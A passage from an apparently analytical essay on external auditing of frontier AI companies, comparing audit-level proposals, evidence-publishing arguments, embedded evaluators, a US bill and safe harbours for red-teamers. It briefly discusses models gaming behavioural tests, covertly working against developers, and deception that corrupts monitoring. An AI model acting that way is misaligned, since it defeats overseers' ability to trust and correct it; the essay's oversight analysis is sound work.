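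These cases are more relevant to evidence that an AI company withholds for commercial reasons, but the comparison is still imperfect. A patent can protect a medicine after its trial results become public, while a training method may lose much of its value once rivals can read it. Anthropic also argued that the details it removed from METR's November assessment could speed up other developers, a risk with no real equivalent in a flu trial. And the Cochrane team needed about five years to get from its first requests to its full review. An AI model would be long out of date by then.

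Some of what the outsiders found would have been harmless to publish in any field. For example, the most damaging fact about the claim that Tamiflu prevented pneumonia was that the trials never defined pneumonia. Similarly, if the testers of an AI model never defined "usable help" with a virus, a company could disclose that without releasing any transcripts.

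## Proposals for confidential audits and for public evidence

Roche offered the Cochrane team confidential access to its Tamiflu data, but the team held out until the files were public. AI researchers proposed versions of both arrangements in 2026. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out a system of confidential audits for AI companies. In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that outside investigators should publish the evidence itself wherever they can.

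### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues think that openness alone can't show people how far to trust the leading AI companies. Many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential, and it takes an expert to interpret them. Other industries deal with this by letting independent auditors read sensitive material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

The group would audit a whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and still wrong about the danger. The company may use a riskier version in its own offices, or loosen a safeguard a week after the audit. Each report would state the assumptions its conclusions depend on, and would lapse if they stopped being true. It would also carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much the auditor had to take on trust:

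| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Hidden models; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
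| AAL-3, high | Years | Every model in full, and any system, process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR's November assessment of Anthropic seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It was long enough for AAL-2, but METR relied heavily on the company's records, whereas an AAL-2 auditor should rely mainly on evidence gathered firsthand.

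The public could learn a lot from the labels about what a reviewer was able to see. If the company in the first example announced that its virologist had done an AAL-1 audit, readers would know that she had largely taken the company's word that there was no second test with worse results.

The independence rules get stricter at each level. An AAL-1 auditor mainly has to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, disclosure of contract terms, and a requirement that auditors have several sources of income. AAL-3 is the first level that requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Companies could therefore keep paying their own auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the only levels likely to be used soon, although Brundage and colleagues want researchers to look urgently for other ways to pay. They also propose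 standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, would read the full report. Everyone else might get a summary or redacted version in a standard format that gives the scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. Outsiders could dispute that reasoning, but a clearer report would not require anyone to respond to, for example, a nurse who thinks the company's danger threshold is too high.

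### Why Cotra wants the evidence itself

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of auditing and verification is premature, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. An auditor needs a definite claim to check and an accepted way to check it. Cotra thinks companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A company can report that its model scored well on behavioural tests, but training may just have taught the model to do well on those tests.

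She eventually wants common safety standards, enforced uniformly across the industry and across borders. But she doesn't think anyone can usefully discuss them before finding out what companies do now and how well it works. So she wants outside investigators to behave less like auditors and more like scientists, who come up with hypotheses, look for evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own judgement on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the investigators'.

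Cotra expects rival companies to benefit, since they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents and find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private. Scientists outside the industry could help write the standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company staff from faster progress, so they might well balance speed and safety differently. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones, even if the conflict-of-interest rules had loopholes.

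Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which she worked on. The investigators published their methods but not their prompts or code, and she writes that a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine". That is a high standard, but readers still have the investigators' blind spots. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed beforehand, and that the investigators could not question the main model involved.

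Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published the assessment from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Cotra had accepted that redactions to protect intellectual property would prevent perfect transparency, but in this case they prevented most transparency. Her approach will probably work much better for embarrassing past events, such as OpenAI's break-in, than for Anthropic's rate of progress, which is one of the company's most valuable secrets.

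### Where the two proposals conflict

The two camps overlap. Both want deep access and published methods, and three METR employees co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with many others, though the three don't necessarily endorse all of it.

They disagree about whether readers should rely on an expert's judgement. An assurance level describes how much the auditor saw and how hard it would have been to fool her, but not whether anyone knows how to interpret what she saw. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out nearly every lie and still misjudge the risk. METR's uncertainty about how to interpret much of Anthropic's evidence supports Cotra on this point.

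Cotra's argument is strongest for open scientific questions, such as whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in use. But confidential audits can answer many other useful questions. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an AAL-2 finding that a company followed its own release procedure. A competent auditor can confirm an ordinary fact like this without publishing the company's meeting minutes. Confidential audits also suit hazard information and the details of how a company protects its models from theft.

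So the two programmes could mostly share the work. They still conflict when a company treats the evidence on an open scientific question as a trade secret. The public could then get only the audit team's interpretation of evidence that other experts might interpret differently.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research proposes a design somewhere between the two. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo is now trying this at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It will test four claims about whether models work covertly against their developer. One is that models have not attempted this during internal use, which a single clear counterexample would refute. Another is that "strong" tests do not bring out such behaviour, and that result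 depends on how strong the tests were. Cotra's objection applies much more to this claim than to the one about internal use.

Evaluators can also publish some useful information with almost no risk. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises them to explain why they built a test, which risk it addresses and where its results apply. The virologist could publish all of that without revealing any steps.

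### The conditions in the open letter

The open letter that Geoffrey Hinton and others signed in September would change what embedded evaluators can see and say, as well as setting conditions on money and on using several organisations.

The signatories want evaluators to see everything the company's senior risk staff can see, except sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They also want evaluators to speak to staff one to one, which seems to rule out the company minders that Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing that autumn. Evaluators could take findings directly to the board, and would have reasonable protection if the company sued them over an unflattering conclusion.

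They could publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. The company could remove passages only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. These grounds are narrower than those in METR's terms, under which Anthropic could remove anything non-public. But Anthropic would probably say that the details it removed in November were critical intellectual property, and the letter doesn't name anyone to decide whether they were. The time limit also applies only to the redaction process, so a redacted passage could stay secret permanently.

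The AI Evaluator Forum's letter therefore deals well with what evaluators can see, and fairly well with what they can publish. It lets the company choose the evaluator. Evaluators could reach the board, but the letter doesn't require the board to reply, and it gives the public no new way to reopen a decision. The signatories seem aware of these limits, because they call embedding a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not a replacement. They include Miles Brundage, the lead author of the audit proposal.

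The proposal would mainly burden companies, which would have to trust more outsiders with their secrets. Some signatories could gain from it. For example, the head of the research organisation Transluce signed the letter in September, and OpenAI chose Transluce as one of its four embedded assessors in November. That is a reason to read the letter carefully, but the conditions would restrict evaluators as well as companies.

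OpenAI's agreements give some idea of how much companies will accept. Six Apollo employees will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

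The rule about employees guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it would also restrict the embedded virologist. If an engineer told her that staff had known about the failures for three weeks, she could not publish this without a document or the company's confirmation. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

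### What the FRONTIER Act would require

A law could stop companies from withdrawing such access when they dislike the results. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the US House on 23 July 2026, with four co-sponsors from both parties.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its toughest rules to companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could then demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff.

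Suppose the virologist works for one of these organisations and finds a company's safeguards inadequate:

1. Her organisation sends its report to the company and to a senior Commerce official at the same time, so the company can't bury it.
2. Within 14 days, the company must tell the organisation in writing what it will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the organisation must give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
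4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, including its internal use by the company. The department could also order a further assessment to check an earlier one, somewhat similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

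This answers the question of who has to respond much better than any voluntary scheme does. The bill is also fairly strict about redactions, which the company would have to describe and justify. However, it doesn't require a statement of whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material, whereas METR's current terms allow METR to make one.

The bill does less for the public. If a redaction looks too broad, the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general can ask the Commerce official to review it, but a journalist or a nurse can't. The bill also exempts the department's copies of assessment reports and supporting material from freedom-of-information requests like the one that helped the Cochrane team. Members of the public could report a serious incident to the department, which "may" review their reports but must review those from developers.

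The bill would also require the verifiers to assess whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, a question that technical skill can't settle.

Each company would still choose its own licensed verifier, and the bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to later regulations. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, which gives it a good reason not to be lenient. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might risk doing the work without some protection from lawsuits, but these limits would leave victims with very little legal recourse against the verifier.

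The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. Kelley reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, had been pushing for a committee to take it up that month. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. If the bill isn't law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

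### Protecting researchers whom nobody chose

Under all these proposals, a company or a government decides who gets confidential access. The Japanese doctor who spotted the gap in the Tamiflu evidence needed nobody's approval, but people who test AI models without approval may need protection.

In 2024, a group of researchers proposed a *safe harbour*, a commitment by companies not to sue good-faith testers of their models or close their accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argues that this was necessary because companies could suspend testers' accounts, often with little explanation and no formal appeal, which might deter researchers who needed the same accounts for other work. Existing safe harbours covered people looking for security flaws, but not those checking whether a model gave harmful or untrustworthy answers. The researchers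 reviewed the policies of seven large AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* adds that many companies blocked requests in ways that kept researchers from finding problems.

Efforts to protect outside evaluators have made some progress. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for researchers who follow established good practice, as long as the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's immunity covers only licensed verifiers.

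A safe harbour helps most with the questions that confidential review handles worst. The company doesn't choose the researcher or edit her report, and she can return to the subject whenever new evidence appears. The company doesn't have to answer her, but she can show her evidence to an audience that will notice if the company stays silent.

A public critic sees only what the company has released. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

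The other drawback of safe harbours is that attackers can pose as researchers. A company needs to be able to close the account of someone who asks forty questions about making a virus. Safe harbours could exclude a few such subjects, or cover them only for researchers who register first. They seem best suited to problems such as discrimination, fraud and bad medical advice, where publishing the evidence helps hardly anyone do harm.

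### How much access an audit needs

Whether someone without inside access can do a useful audit depends partly on the subject. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit and varied three resources: access to the model's inner workings, the number of questions the auditor could ask, and computing power. A small neural network played the auditor. They trained it with each combination of resources and measured how well it did:

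- *Fairness.* The auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups, using 1,650 small models. More questions and computing power helped more than a look inside.
- *Manipulation.* The auditor had to notice when a developer passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Here access to the inner workings was decisive.
- *Lies.* The auditor tried to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one layer of a model's internal calculations was crucial, but seeing more did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. Extra computing power did.

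These results suggest that auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another. Suppose, hypothetically, that an auditor who asks 1,000 questions from outside does as well as one who asks 100 and can look inside. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets could then offer the extra 900 questions instead of inside access. The authors hope this will give the two sides more room to negotiate. One of them, Daniel Ho, had also signed the open letter asking for employee-level access.

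The simulations are simpler than a real audit. The first two used small models that the researchers had built themselves, and in all three the auditor learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors often lack. The experiments also involved testing models rather than reading records, and testing a model cannot reveal, for example, that staff knew about a failure for three weeks.

Even so, the findings give a reason to be selective about confidential access. A university team with a safe harbour and enough money for queries and computing could check a model for discrimination from outside, while an auditor who suspects the company of swapping answers needs to look inside. Outside testing has risks too, since people can use even ordinary access to copy a model's abilities or extract some of its training data. But when a test works from outside, many teams can repeat it, and the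 company doesn't have to decide which of them to trust.
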